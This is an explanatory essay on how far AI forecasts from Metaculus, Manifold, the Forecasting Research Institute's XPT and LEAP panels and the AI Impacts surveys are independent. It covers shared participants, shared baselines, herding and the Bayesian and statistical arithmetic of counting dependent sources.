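# Overlapping membership and shared information among AI forecasting platforms, panels and surveys

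## Where do AI forecasts come from, and what would make them independent?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence estimate such things as when machines will match people at every task, how much of the economy will use AI by 2030, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Most published estimates come from public websites where anyone can forecast, recruited panels of experts and proven forecasters, or surveys of AI researchers. People often cite several of these sources together and treat agreement among them as a reason for confidence. The strength of that reason depends on how independent the sources are. They share some members, recruiting networks, funders and background reading, and forecasters in one can often look up the estimates from another.

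Two commenters on Logan Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew different conclusions from the agreement among AI forecasts. One noted that surveys and two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, all put the risk of catastrophe at 5–10%, and concluded that "none of these methodologies is wildly flawed". The other replied that the agreement "only suggests that they're highly correlated".

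The first commenter is right about faults specific to one method. If Manifold's play money distorted its prices, an emailed questionnaire would have no reason to go wrong in the same way. But agreement can't rule out faults common to all the methods. The agreement was also looser than the commenter implied, since Zoellner's post started from a Manifold price of 13%.

### Platforms, panels and surveys

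Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly. Anyone can sign up, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the comments under each question as a place where forecasters learn from each other. The site then publishes a community prediction, which is the median of the users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. This number can change when people join or leave, even if nobody revises their forecast. In an example from the site's FAQ, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

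Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't pull later ones toward them. By default, it also leaves bots out of the aggregate. It says crowds do well because each person has separate information and biases, and the biases mostly cancel out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. A trader who thinks an event is more likely than the current price implies can buy YES shares, each of which pays one mana if the event happens. Buying raises the price, which is read as a percentage to give the forecast. Manifold fills each order first from limit orders (standing offers by other traders at a stated price) and then from an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade. The forecast therefore reflects how much mana people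 will stake as well as how many hold a view. Anyone can create a market, and its creator normally decides how it resolves.

Market incentives work badly for questions about extinction. Nobody could collect a payout on YES, and a market that closes in 2100 gives traders little incentive to correct a wrong price today. One of Zoellner's critics thought such a market probably acts as a "(weirdly weighted) poll", which seems fair.

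A superforecaster is someone with a certified record of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to become one. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of the ACE tournament, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Good Judgment Inc. added the others after they did very well on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. They earned these records on geopolitical questions, which doesn't by itself show that they are skilled at forecasting AI.

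The Forecasting Research Institute has run two of the best-known panels. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-run dangers, including AI. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* dates LEAP's fifth wave to 23 February 2026. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can track how individuals' views change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this as an advantage over one-off surveys, along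 with some protection against their framing effects, selection bias and anchoring.

The surveys of AI authors reach far more people. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published in the past year at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. To keep people with strong views on risk from dominating the sample, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to answer, but argues that they are too few to matter. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of very capable machines put the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, the same as the whole group.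 This comparison is a good check on whether enthusiasts skewed the median, but it can't show whether the indifferent majority all got the same impression from the same headlines.

### Unrelated errors

Two sources are independent, in the sense that matters for confidence, when an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. Checking whether their forecasts move together does not test for this.

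Forecasts can be "highly correlated", as the LessWrong reply charges, without being dependent. Two good thermometers in the same garden rise and fall together almost perfectly over a year because both track the temperature, even though neither affects the other and their small errors are unrelated. Similarly, competent forecasters give high probabilities to things that are going to happen and low probabilities to things that aren't, so their forecasts would be strongly correlated even if they had never met or read any of the same material.

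Suppose both thermometers are now indoors, beside a radiator that adds four degrees to their readings. The room is at 20 degrees, and the thermometers read 24.1 and 23.8. They agree to within a third of a degree, but both are wrong by about four. Comparing them more carefully won't reveal the error, because subtracting one reading from the other cancels the four degrees they share. You need a third thermometer across the room, or some other way of knowing the temperature.

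One way to tell whether forecasts that agree are right is to wait for the outcome. A question about electricity use in 2030 will eventually be resolved, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasters who predicted it. Until the outcome is known, two sources that are both right can look exactly like two sources that share a mistake. One can only check for a known link through which a single error could have reached both.

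### Five kinds of overlap

The most obvious link between forecasts is shared participants. One person can forecast on Metaculus, trade on Manifold and sit on an expert panel, so the same misjudgement can affect three published numbers. XPT and LEAP both recruited some of their participants from among certified superforecasters, so some people may well have taken part in both.

Two groups of forecasters with no members in common could still have learnt what to expect of AI from the same friends and blogs if they were recruited from the same community. One such community is effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, which has many members who work on risks from AI. Metaculus lists both EA and AI among its main subjects, and Manifold's FAQ gives "Effective Altruism topics including artificial intelligence" as one of the uses of its markets. These descriptions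 don't show how many forecasters on the two platforms share the same sources, which would have to be counted.

Forecasters may also make the same errors because they see the same evidence. LEAP supplies background information with its questions, often including a current estimate. For a question on the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, respondents saw a baseline of 2%. A later revision of the paper behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert had forecast 18% for 2030 and the median member of the public 10%. An expert who expected ninefold growth would forecast 18% from a baseline of 2%, but 37% from a baseline of 4.1%. Every respondent, expert or not, saw the same baseline, so any error it caused could be shared across their forecasts. Nobody knows how many people reasoned in multiples, and Murphy and colleagues had no group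 that answered without the old figure.

Forecasters can agree because they share evidence, even when that evidence is sound. In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. The experts' median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, though the two groups were recruited in very different ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he said 40%. He had given a lot of weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. He guessed that the others hadn't seen it or had paid more attention to the prize rules, under which a solution must wait at least two years after publication. If the prize rules explain the low medians, both groups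 had the same good reason for a low forecast, and it would be a mistake to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Forecasters may also see each other's numbers. In the comments, Zoellner told a critic to pretend that his starting point was "JUST the manifold market", and he wanted to move from it only for an argument that the traders hadn't already heard. This is a defensible way to form an opinion, but if he then filled in a survey, his answer would largely repeat Manifold's price, and a reader who took the agreement between the survey and the market as confirmation would be counting the market twice. Moving toward the crowd's number because it is the crowd's is usually called herding. Respondents may do it just because they think the crowd is better informed than they are.

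Several sources can also share organisers or funders. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both XPT and LEAP. Philip Tetlock, whose team coined the word "superforecaster" during the ACE tournament, is a co-author of the LEAP paper, and so is Mayland. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, helped to pay for LEAP. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of Metaculus's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Organisers are more likely to influence results through habit than through a wish to please funders. They decide which questions to ask, whom to invite and what background to print, and they can carry a habit from one project to the next without wanting a particular answer. AI Impacts reasonably answers the charge that surveys are skewed to please funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of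 it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

None of these links guarantees a shared error. Mayland had the same question and background text as everyone else on LEAP, but gave a forecast twice the median. Mistakes can spread through an overlap, but it takes outcomes or experiments to find out whether any did.

### Comparing like with like

All of this assumes that the sources are answering the same question, and often they aren't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a large effect from wording alone. They asked one random group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked another group the same thing about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap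 is hard to explain by any difference between the two events, though the two questions also had different lead-ins.

The format of the question also affects the answer. Respondents who were asked to name the year in which the chance for "every task" would reach 50% put it 17 years away. For those who were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities, the answer was 34 years. Two surveys that used different formats would therefore appear to disagree by 17 years even if their respondents believed the same thing. Optimists given fixed years and sceptics asked to name a year could also arrive at the same date, which could be mistaken for a consensus.

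The 5–10% figure that started the LessWrong exchange has this problem. Manifold's traders were betting on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and got medians of 5% or 10% depending on the version. When the survey question has no further conditions, its event includes everything in Manifold's and more, so its probability should be higher than Manifold's 13%, but it was lower. If both figures are taken at face value, the typical researcher and the market disagreed by more than the gap between the two numbers. Another commenter in the same thread put extinction at 20–40% and the loss of most of humanity's long-run prospects much higher. Either figure could be reported as that person's "p(doom)", the forum's shorthand for the chance of catastrophe.

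LEAP panelists gave an average answer of 23% for a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for events. Someone who was certain of rapid progress but expected the panel to split evenly over whether it had happened should have answered 50%. The institute has since changed the wording of its report. Because the 23% is a forecast of panelists' later judgments, it isn't directly comparable with a Metaculus probability about AI itself.

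## How much does a second agreeing source add?

A second source that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it was more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. If it would have agreed either way, its agreement adds nothing, however accurate the source is.

### Agreement as evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this exact. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A 20% chance that a claim is true means odds of 1:4, one part for the claim and four against. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

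Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper about how lay people can choose between experts who disagree, applied the rule to two people who believe the same thing. Call them X and Y. Once X has asserted a claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, claim false)

where the bar means "given that". Someone who copies X without thinking is certain to agree in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay put.

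Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true, then finds three sources that endorse it. Each source is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so each independent endorsement triples the odds. If all three are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. If one source copied another, there are only two independent endorsements, and the odds are 9:4, or 69%. If two sources copied the third, the odds are 3:4, or 43%, so the claim is still more likely false than true despite the three endorsements.

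Goldman shows that Y's agreement with X can add nothing even if Y doesn't always follow X. Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of Y's chance of agreeing when X is right to its chance of agreeing when X is wrong is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and it would also be 1 if both chances were 40%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement is uninformative because Y's departures from X are unrelated to X's mistakes.

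The same arithmetic applies when forecasters disagree, and Goldman concludes that a small group can then outweigh a large one. If ten forecasters all took their optimism from one essay, together they multiply the odds by 3. Two equally reliable pessimists who worked separately divide the odds by 9.

### Followers who use their judgement

The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey think this approach dismisses too many followers. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, and gives a qualified defence of going by how many people hold a view. In his main example, described in Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, you hear a meteorologist forecast a cold day, and then find that several sensible people who know the meteorologist's record believe the forecast. They may be poor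 meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, in which case their belief should raise your confidence.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow will be cold. A meteorologist, who is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a fraud who is right half the time, forecasts cold. The listener should raise the estimate to 70%. Then a neighbour, who can tell experts from frauds and follows only experts, repeats the forecast. The neighbour has no independent opinion about the weather, but the listener now knows that the meteorologist is an expert and should raise the estimate to 90%.

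Goldman's formula gives the same answer. The neighbour is nearly four times as likely to repeat the forecast if it is true as if it is false, because experts are right more often than frauds. So Coady's example doesn't refute the formula, though it shows that someone can defer completely on the weather and still be worth listening to. The extra support disappears once the listener has looked up the meteorologist's record, because the neighbour had no other information to add.

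Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument about how people defer using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks Beth's working, or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic, Lackey says his agreement gives an onlooker some further reason to trust the answer. Lackey accepts that blind copying adds nothing, but she attributes this to the copier's irrationality and sees no need for a general principle about dependence.

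Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say the chicken is male. Their combined verdict is 90% likely to be right, the same as one person's verdict alone, even if they all discovered the method separately and have never met. The extra verdicts add nothing because anyone who knew the method and had heard one verdict could have predicted the rest. Forecasters who separately extend the same trend line by the same rule are in much the same position.

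Barnett makes predictability the general test, and it handles Lackey's cases well. If Beth is right five times in six, her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad copies her answer and always keeps it after checking, his agreement leaves the figure at 83%. But if he catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, he is certain to agree when she is right and only 50% likely to agree when she is wrong. That is a ratio of 2, so confidence should rise to 91%. If he had solved the problem without looking at her paper, and were as reliable as she is, it should rise to 96%.

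When experts persuade rather than copy each other, their verdicts become more dependent, yet their agreement may become more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, describes two experts who, by talking, can rule out enough alternatives to reach a true hypothesis that neither could have reached alone. Wright uses this example against a purported proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more independent experts is always better evidence, other things being equal. Dellsén assumed that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Because dependent groups agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. The result reverses if the two groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false.

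Suppose Iris and Jill each accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Working separately, they both accept 64% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, so their joint acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. If discussion raises the 64% to 78% and leaves the 4% unchanged, the factor rises to 19.5. If discussion instead raises the 4% to 18% and leaves the 64% unchanged, the factor falls to 3.6. Each expert's individual accuracy is the same in all three cases. Judging whether contact between forecasters has done harm therefore requires knowing whether it made them agree more often on true claims or on false ones.

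### A forecaster who has seen the community prediction

The reader in the earlier example thought a claim 20% likely and raised that to 43% after one endorsement. That endorsement could come from the crowd on a forecasting platform, and a second from an expert panelist who looked up the community prediction before answering and then agreed with it.

If the forecaster copied the crowd's number from the screen, the reader should stay at 43%. If she wrote down her answer before she looked, and is as reliable as the crowd, the reader should move to 69%. Most real forecasters are probably somewhere in between. Suppose she examines the crowd's view and agrees with it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Her agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the reader should move to 53%.

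In this sense, Lackey is right about a forecaster who checks. But how much her agreement adds depends on how readily she would have accepted the crowd's forecast if it were mistaken, and effort alone doesn't determine that. If she spent an afternoon reading the comments where the crowd explained its reasons, her ratio could still be near 1.

Coady's argument implies that a second source can also add support when she knows little about the claim itself but defers to the platform because she knows its record is good. Her deference is useful to a reader who has never heard of the platform, but a reader who can look up the record gains nothing from it, or from a hundred other people who defer for the same reason.

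A forecaster's accuracy is a poor guide to how much their agreement adds. Barnett imagines a student, Dawn, who polls three friends and adopts the majority answer. If the friends work independently and each is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. Yet somebody who already knows the three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a panel member who always enters a platform's community prediction could build an excellent record without adding anything to what the platform had published.

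Small differences between forecasts don't prove independence either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, when he writes the opposite. He is still right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's except whether he rolled a six. A forecaster who sees 30% on the screen and enters 27% or 34% for no particular reason adds the same sort of noise.

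A person can also be independent on some questions but not others. Barnett describes a version in which Chad copies Beth whenever she notes that she is 90% sure, and otherwise works through the problem himself. His agreement adds information only when he does the work himself. A forecaster might likewise accept the crowd's number on chip exports, which she knows little about, but work out her own on a benchmark she uses every week. A single rating of her independence would not show this difference.

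Moving partway toward other people's views causes a subtler kind of double-counting. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which Beatrice starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.6 after hearing Adam's view. If she split the difference, Adam is at 0.8. Charlie also starts at 0.4. If he averages his 0.4 with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's revised 0.6, he gets 0.6, whereas the three original views average 0.53. He has counted Adam one and a half times and Beatrice only half. Beatrice's revision was reasonable, but Charlie needed her original number, and a published forecast rarely shows what the forecaster thought before taking in other people's views.

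### How many sources are five sources worth?

Many AI forecasts are dates or quantities. For these, it is more natural to ask how far off the average of several forecasts will be.

Suppose n sources each estimate the year of some milestone. Their errors average out at zero over many such questions and have the same standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. Any two sources have the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

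σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m fully independent sources, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which solved for the number of independent experts who would leave a decision maker as uncertain as n dependent experts would. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, where ρ is the pairwise correlation between the dependent experts' errors. Clemen and Winkler called the upper limits "remarkably low".

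With five sources and an error correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. No number of further sources can bring it above 1.7. If a single source typically misses by 10 years, averaging has these effects:

| Sources averaged | Effective number at ρ = 0.6 | Typical error at ρ = 0.6 | Typical error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.9 years | 7.1 years |
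| 5 | 1.5 | 8.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.9 years | 2.2 years |
| No limit | 1.7 | 7.7 years | 0 |

Adding a second source gives nearly half of the improvement that averaging can achieve. Going from five sources to twenty, which might require years of new surveys, reduces the typical error by about four months.

Each source's error can be split into a part that all the sources share and a part of its own. At a correlation of 0.6, the shared part is typically 7.7 years and the separate part 6.3. Averaging five sources reduces the separate part to 2.8 years but leaves the shared part unchanged.

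This also makes the spread of the forecasts misleading. The five dates will scatter around their average by about 6.3 years, since only the separate parts make them differ. Dividing that scatter by the square root of five, the usual formula for the standard error, suggests that the average will miss by 2.8 years, but it will typically miss by 8.2 years.

The formula depends a good deal on its assumption that the two sources are equally accurate. If one source typically misses by 10 years, the other typically misses by 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the worse source is exactly zero. A simple average of the two would typically miss by 13 years, which is worse than using the first source alone.

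Unequal correlations also matter. If two of three sources are copies of each other and the third is independent, the average correlation is one third, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.8. That is right for a simple average of the three, but a reader who noticed and dropped the copy would instead have two independent sources. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) found that the equivalent number can be calculated exactly for some models of experts but only bounded for others. Clemen and Winkler focused mainly on jointly normal errors, partly because this made the mathematics manageable.

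The errors must also centre on zero, because the formula has no term for a shared bias. If every source regularly puts milestones ten years too late, their average will also be about ten years too late.

Finally, ρ has to be the correlation between errors. Correlations between the forecasts themselves are much easier to find. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists values from 0.6 to 0.97 in fields such as medicine and sports forecasting. But the readings of two good thermometers in a garden would be just as highly correlated, because both track the same temperature, and they would still be worth averaging.

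Broomell and Budescu's model helps explain how people who never talk can make similar forecasts. In the model, each judge takes a weighted average of some cues, with a little random error. Forecasts are more alike when judges weight the cues similarly, but the correlation between the cues is central. Forecasters who use different cues can therefore still make similar forecasts. For example, if one looked only at spending on data centres and another only at benchmark scores, their forecasts would, with no random error, be exactly as correlated as spending and scores are.

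### Better than a random member

A crowd whose members make the same mistakes can still be a better guide than one of its members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no higher than that of a randomly drawn member. The draw may favour some members, such as those with better records.

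One side of their condition contains the squared bias and variance of the crowd's weighted average. That variance rises as the members' judgments become more correlated. The other side contains the members' own squared biases and variances, weighted by each member's chance of selection. Both sides are lower when the judgments track the outcome more closely. The condition applies whatever the shape of the distributions.

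The squared error of a simple average of forecasts is never larger than the expected squared error of one member's forecast, if each member is equally likely to be picked. This is because the members' average squared error always equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts around it. Suppose three forecasters predict 2035, 2045 and 2055, all too early for an event that happens in 2060. Their squared errors are 625, 225 and 25, which average about 292. Their average forecast, 2045, has a squared error of 225, and the difference of about 67 is the variance of the three dates. The gain from averaging shrinks as the forecasts converge and reaches zero when they are identical.

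Picking one forecaster can be more accurate than using the crowd if the reader is good enough at choosing. A reader who picked the 2055 forecaster nine times out of ten, and otherwise picked one of the other two at random, would have an expected squared error of 65. But readers rarely know in advance which forecaster to pick. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that some set of weights, fixed beforehand, always makes the crowd wise, and that a weighted average is almost always preferable to choosing the best member unless one can identify that person with certainty.

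They also found, surprisingly, that a crowd does best when its members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. They compare this to an investor holding an asset that does well when the others do badly. By the formula for the effective number, two equally accurate sources with an error correlation of −0.3 are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones.

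Barnett similarly concludes that if two people have complementary skills and never both get the same problem wrong, an answer they share must be right. Perfect cases are unlikely, but weaker ones seem realistic, such as an economist and an engineer who tend to be wrong about different things.

The best source to add may be a less accurate one, if its errors are less closely related to those of the source a reader already has. Suppose the first source typically misses by 10 years. Averaging it with an equally accurate source whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with its own would reduce the typical error to 9.5 years. Averaging it instead with a source that typically misses by 12 years, but whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would reduce it to 7.8 years.

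Beating a random member is a modest achievement, though. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the information participants received had made their predictions more biased. The crowd wasn't particularly accurate, but it did better than its individual members in every version.

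## How many of the same people and communities stand behind the forecasts?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people forecast for more than one of these sources, so the overlap can only be inferred from how each source found its forecasters. It is clearest among superforecasters, because there are few of them and one institute repeatedly invites them back.

### Superforecasters who come back

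XPT had 89 superforecasters in 2022. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute invited 67, and 60 took part. The institute recruited superforecasters again for a survey about AI and the US economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that they found these forecasters through "our existing connections". They contacted 54, and 38 completed the survey. Their definition of a superforecaster matches LEAP's almost word for word, so both studies, like XPT, drew on the pool that Good Judgment maintains.

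Superforecasters accept these invitations far more often than experts do. Among superforecasters, 90% accepted for LEAP and 70% for the economic survey. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's main invitation lists took part, and 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished their survey. Because superforecasters are a small group and most of them accept, some of the same people are bound to take part each time.

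The number of superforecasters who took part in both XPT and LEAP depends on the size of the pool they were drawn from. If the institute had picked at random from 200 willing superforecasters for each, about 27 of LEAP's 60 would also have been in XPT. With a pool of 120, the expected overlap would be about 45, and the actual overlap couldn't be below 29, because XPT's 89 and LEAP's 60 add up to 149. Recruiting through existing connections would probably raise the overlap above these random figures, since organisers know past participants best.

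Some superforecasters also help to run the studies. Dan Mayland, who gave the 40% forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems, is an author of both the LEAP paper and the economic survey. According to his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he has also analysed the other panelists' written reasons. Five of the economic survey's 15 authors, including Mayland, also worked on the LEAP paper.

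Forecasters drawn from a shared pool can still give different answers. In February 2026 LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the economic survey, and 55 superforecasters replied. Their median chance of "slow" AI progress by 2030 was 26%, compared with 40.5% in the original survey. The original survey began in October, so some of the gap may reflect four months of AI news. Both groups had a median forecast of 2.5% a year for economic growth in 2030.

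The overlap among members of the public has been partly counted. LEAP invited about 2,600 people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About 1,400 took part. Murphy and colleagues matched 832 of them to forecasts they had made in an earlier project, on matters such as Meta's share price and the temperature in May. The replies were weighted to match the US population on characteristics including age, income and party, but no weighting can make practised forecasters representative of people who have never thought about probabilities. The 401 members of the public in the economic survey came from the same website.

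### Experts from the same lists

LEAP and the economic survey looked for experts in nearly the same places. Both searched a database of economics papers for authors who write about AI, then added speakers at conferences on AI and the economy and members of a well-known panel of US economists. For industry experts, both started with the companies whose models had used the most computing power or ranked highest on a public leaderboard, then added AI companies that had raised a lot of money. For policy experts, both sampled think tank staff using the same two published lists.

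Karger's team skipped every third name after the top ten on one list of 300 economists to avoid pestering people whom another project was inviting. This reduces the number of people who appear in two studies. It does less to make the forecasts independent, since economists next to each other on a list of the most-cited authors on AI have probably read each other's papers.

The same kinds of people may also reply each time. Karger and colleagues invited every living winner of the economics Nobel they could reach, along with other famous economists, but only two of the 69 economists in their final sample came from this group. The economists who replied were younger and less cited than those on the invitation list. In LEAP, about 11% of the listed policy specialists took part, compared with 3.5% of the listed people in industry. If the same kinds of people reply, two panels that use similar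 lists could be more alike than the lists themselves.

The large surveys of AI authors sample from some of the same population as LEAP. LEAP invited lead authors of top-rated papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the conferences AI Impacts also drew its names from. Any overlap could be a large share of LEAP's expert panel but only a small share of AI Impacts' respondents. Even if all 339 LEAP experts had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023, they would have made up only 12% of its 2,778 respondents, too few to move its median far.

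Successive surveys of AI authors also share some respondents. Murphy and colleagues cite two 2022 surveys that matched some respondents to their answers in an earlier survey. This matching can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in one of these surveys to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or just keeping the date 15 to 25 years ahead. A different mix of respondents could also have produced part of the change.

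### When shared members matter

The number of members that two panels of this size share usually wouldn't be enough to determine how independent they are.

Suppose two panels each have n members and publish their average forecast, and that k people sit on both. Everyone's errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two different people have a correlation of r. The correlation between the two panels' errors is then

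(r + (1 − r)k/n²) / (r + (1 − r)/n)

The bottom line is the variance of one panel's average, as a fraction of one person's. The top line is the covariance between the two averages, to which each shared member adds a little. For two panels of 60, the formula gives:

| Correlation between two people's errors | Panels' error correlation, nobody shared | Panels' error correlation, 30 people shared |
|---|---|---|
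| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If people's errors are unrelated, two panels of 60 that share half their members are equivalent to only 1.3 independent sources, rather than two. But if the correlation between individuals' errors is 0.3, two panels with no members in common are equivalent to barely more than one source, and sharing 30 members makes almost no difference. This is because averaging 60 forecasts leaves mostly the errors that people have in common, and those are much the same whether or not the panels share members.

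Two panels' errors are less correlated if the panels come from communities that think differently. Suppose the correlation between members' errors is 0.3 within a panel and 0.1 across panels. If no one sits on both panels, the panels' errors then have a correlation of 0.32, and together the panels are worth about 1.5 independent sources. So for panels that average the forecasts of dozens of people, knowing which communities the members come from is more useful than knowing how many people sit on both.

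This reasoning works less well for a market. A Manifold trader with a lot of mana can move a price much more than one member of a 60-person panel can move the panel's average. If that trader also sits on a panel, the panel and the market may share only one person, but that person may account for a good part of the market's forecast.

### Usernames and impressions

The overlap between the platforms and the panels is hard to count because people can use any username on Metaculus or Manifold, and a different one on each site, while panels have good reason not to reveal who gave which forecast. Public biographies can establish single cases, such as Mayland's two roles, but they over-represent people who benefit from advertising their forecasting. Even a long list of biographies would show only that overlap exists, not whether it involves 2% of forecasters or 40%. Panel organisers could find out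 much more by adding a question at enrolment about where else each person forecasts.

The evidence for the platforms' links with effective altruism is mostly people's impressions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Metaculus as heavily used by effective altruists and by the community around LessWrong, where many people expect human-level AI soon.

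The same post also gives a reason not to infer a platform's forecasts from its reputation. Metaculus users have a reputation for optimism about AI, but their median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. In LEAP's "slow progress" scenario, the slowest offered to its panelists, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. The comparison is rough because the Metaculus question has extra conditions, but on this point the Metaculus forecast was no faster than LEAP's scenario.

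People in these communities read about the same projects. The Forecasting Research Institute posted its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where its 23% figure for "rapid progress" drew criticism. Some people who forecast on AI elsewhere may therefore have followed LEAP's numbers closely.

### Effective altruists on the panels

The panels have better figures. In XPT, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an EA meetup. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had worked for over 200 hours on causes related to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

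The high share of EA meetup-goers among XPT's experts partly reflects the kind of specialists it sought. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Another 15 were general experts on long-run dangers to humanity, and the remaining 33 worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. Many people who study extinction professionally are effective altruists, so a panel of such specialists would almost inevitably include some. The superforecasters offer a better check on the experts' views than a second group of existential-risk specialists would, because so few of them had attended EA meetups.

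LEAP recruited more widely. Murphy and colleagues found EA ties among 28% of the people who joined but only 14% of those they had invited. If these figures are accurate, experts with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely as other experts to join the panel.

The definition is very broad. It covers anyone who publicly endorses EA, describes themselves as affiliated with EA or "EA-adjacent", or focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks in their work. It also covers anyone who has ever had funding ties to EA, or whose employer has. A safety researcher who dislikes effective altruists would therefore count. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute presumably would too, because much of its money comes from funders with ties to EA. Murphy and colleagues chose these rules to get an upper limit, so 28% is best read as the most the share could be.

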